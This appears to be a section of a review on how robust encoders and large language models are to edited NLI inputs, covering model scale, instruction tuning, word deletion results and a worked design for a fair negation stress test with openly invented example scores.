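Gupta and colleagues provide the longest series of model sizes, with up to six per family. On CheckList's tests for duplicate questions, the gains from size were limited and uneven. Accuracy fell by ten points from one size to the next on several tests. On many of the tests where a model scored over 95%, smaller models in its family did just as well. No model scored above 60% on seven of the 53 tests.

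They then fine-tuned two newer models, Llama 2 and Tülu 2, on the same data. Both have 13 billion parameters, about as many as the largest T5, and neither did better than T5 on these tests. Comparisons like this, where the model generation changes but size and task training stay nearly the same, are rare. However, this one covers only one task and models from 2023, and T5's original training had already included a mixture of supervised tasks.

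Instruction training may affect robustness more than size does. *LANTERN* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were more robust to edits than base models, which have had no such training, even when their sizes differed. It also notes that Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did poorly, and concludes that scale alone does not ensure robustness. This is plausible, but Phi-4 also differs from the other models in its training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scale.

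### Encoders and LLMs on the same items

Three recent studies avoid many of these problems by giving the same edited items to encoders and LLMs. Aluguvelly tested slang, emoji and filler words in NLI, Otmakhova and colleagues tested FLUKE's edits of film reviews, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested deleted and shuffled words.

The last of these shows that testing on only one dataset can lead to the wrong conclusion about which generation is more robust. Without nouns, RoBERTa keeps slightly more of its above-chance performance on MNLI than any of the four open LLMs, but less than any of them on RTE. This is probably because RoBERTa was trained on far more examples for MNLI than for RTE, and so learned more of the patterns specific to MNLI.

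The order of harm is much more stable. The table gives the range of retention (R) over RoBERTa and all eight LLMs.

| Dataset | Nouns deleted | Verbs deleted |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 36–72% | 50–81% |
| RTE | 17–48% | 63–87% |
| ANLI | 14–38% | 47–68% |

On every dataset, each of the nine systems keeps more of its score without verbs than without nouns, although the ranges overlap on MNLI. Each system is compared only with itself, so its training, prompt and starting score are the same in both conditions. The result doesn't show that nouns matter more per word, because MNLI has about 40% more nouns than verbs.

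All three studies compare a trained encoder with a prompted LLM, so none can tell whether a difference comes from the model or from the training. The missing case is an LLM with the same training as the encoder. With it, we could split the difference in any robustness score S into two parts:

S(LLM, prompted) − S(encoder, trained) = [S(LLM, prompted) − S(LLM, trained)] + [S(LLM, trained) − S(encoder, trained)]

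The first bracket is the effect of training on the dataset, and the second is the effect of the model. The opposite case, prompting an old model without training it on the dataset, is of little use because RoBERTa with fixed weights could hardly do MNLI.

### A fair comparison, worked through

In stress tests, adding "and false is not true" to a hypothesis lowers fine-tuned models' performance more than adding "and true is true". This test is convenient because the second phrase shows how much adding any phrase lowers performance.

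To test whether LLMs share this weakness, an experimenter could give every model the same three versions of each pair: one unedited, one with the neutral phrase, and one with the phrase that contains "not". The original phrases have been public since 2018, so an LLM may have learned to ignore them. New phrases, such as "and a week is a week" and "and a week is not a month", would reduce that risk.

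RoBERTa and an open LLM would both train on MNLI, with several random seeds, and the untrained LLM would also take the test with several instructions. The experimenter should choose the instructions beforehand and leave them alone while editing the items. The score is the extra harm done by "not", as a share of above-chance performance:

D = 100 × (s_neutral − s_not) / (s_clean − c)

where c is 33.3%. The following results are invented.

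| Model | Unedited | Neutral phrase | Phrase with "not" | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained | 88% | 83% | 77% | 11 |
| LLM, trained | 90% | 86% | 81% | 9 |
| LLM, prompt A | 84% | 82% | 81% | 2 |
| LLM, prompt B | 80% | 77% | 70% | 15 |
| LLM, prompt C | 82% | 80% | 78% | 4 |

The LLM would seem almost immune to the misleading "not" if tested with prompt A alone, but worse than RoBERTa with prompt B alone. Its average over the three prompts is 7 points, four less than RoBERTa's 11. About two of those four points come from the LLM not having trained on MNLI, and the other two from the model itself. But results vary so much between prompts that three prompts are too few to be confident of this.

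Centred accuracy removes the shift towards "contradiction" that we would expect from a model that treats "not" as a cue, so the raw scores should come first. If D falls to zero after centring, the phrase has shifted all the answers in one direction without making the model worse at telling the pairs apart.

The experimenter should then repeat the whole test on pairs written after the LLM's training ended, like those Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made from recent Wikipedia text. If the LLM resists the misleading phrase on MNLI but not on the new pairs, its apparent robustness probably depends on familiarity with MNLI.

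The new set has to be large enough for this. Suppose a model is right on one version and wrong on the other for 10% of the pairs, and the phrase with "not" lowers accuracy by six points more than the neutral one does. With 1,000 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about two points. With 148, the number of cue-free pairs that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept, it is about five points, so the experiment could only just detect the effect in one model. Showing that the effect is smaller in an LLM than in RoBERTa would require many more pairs.
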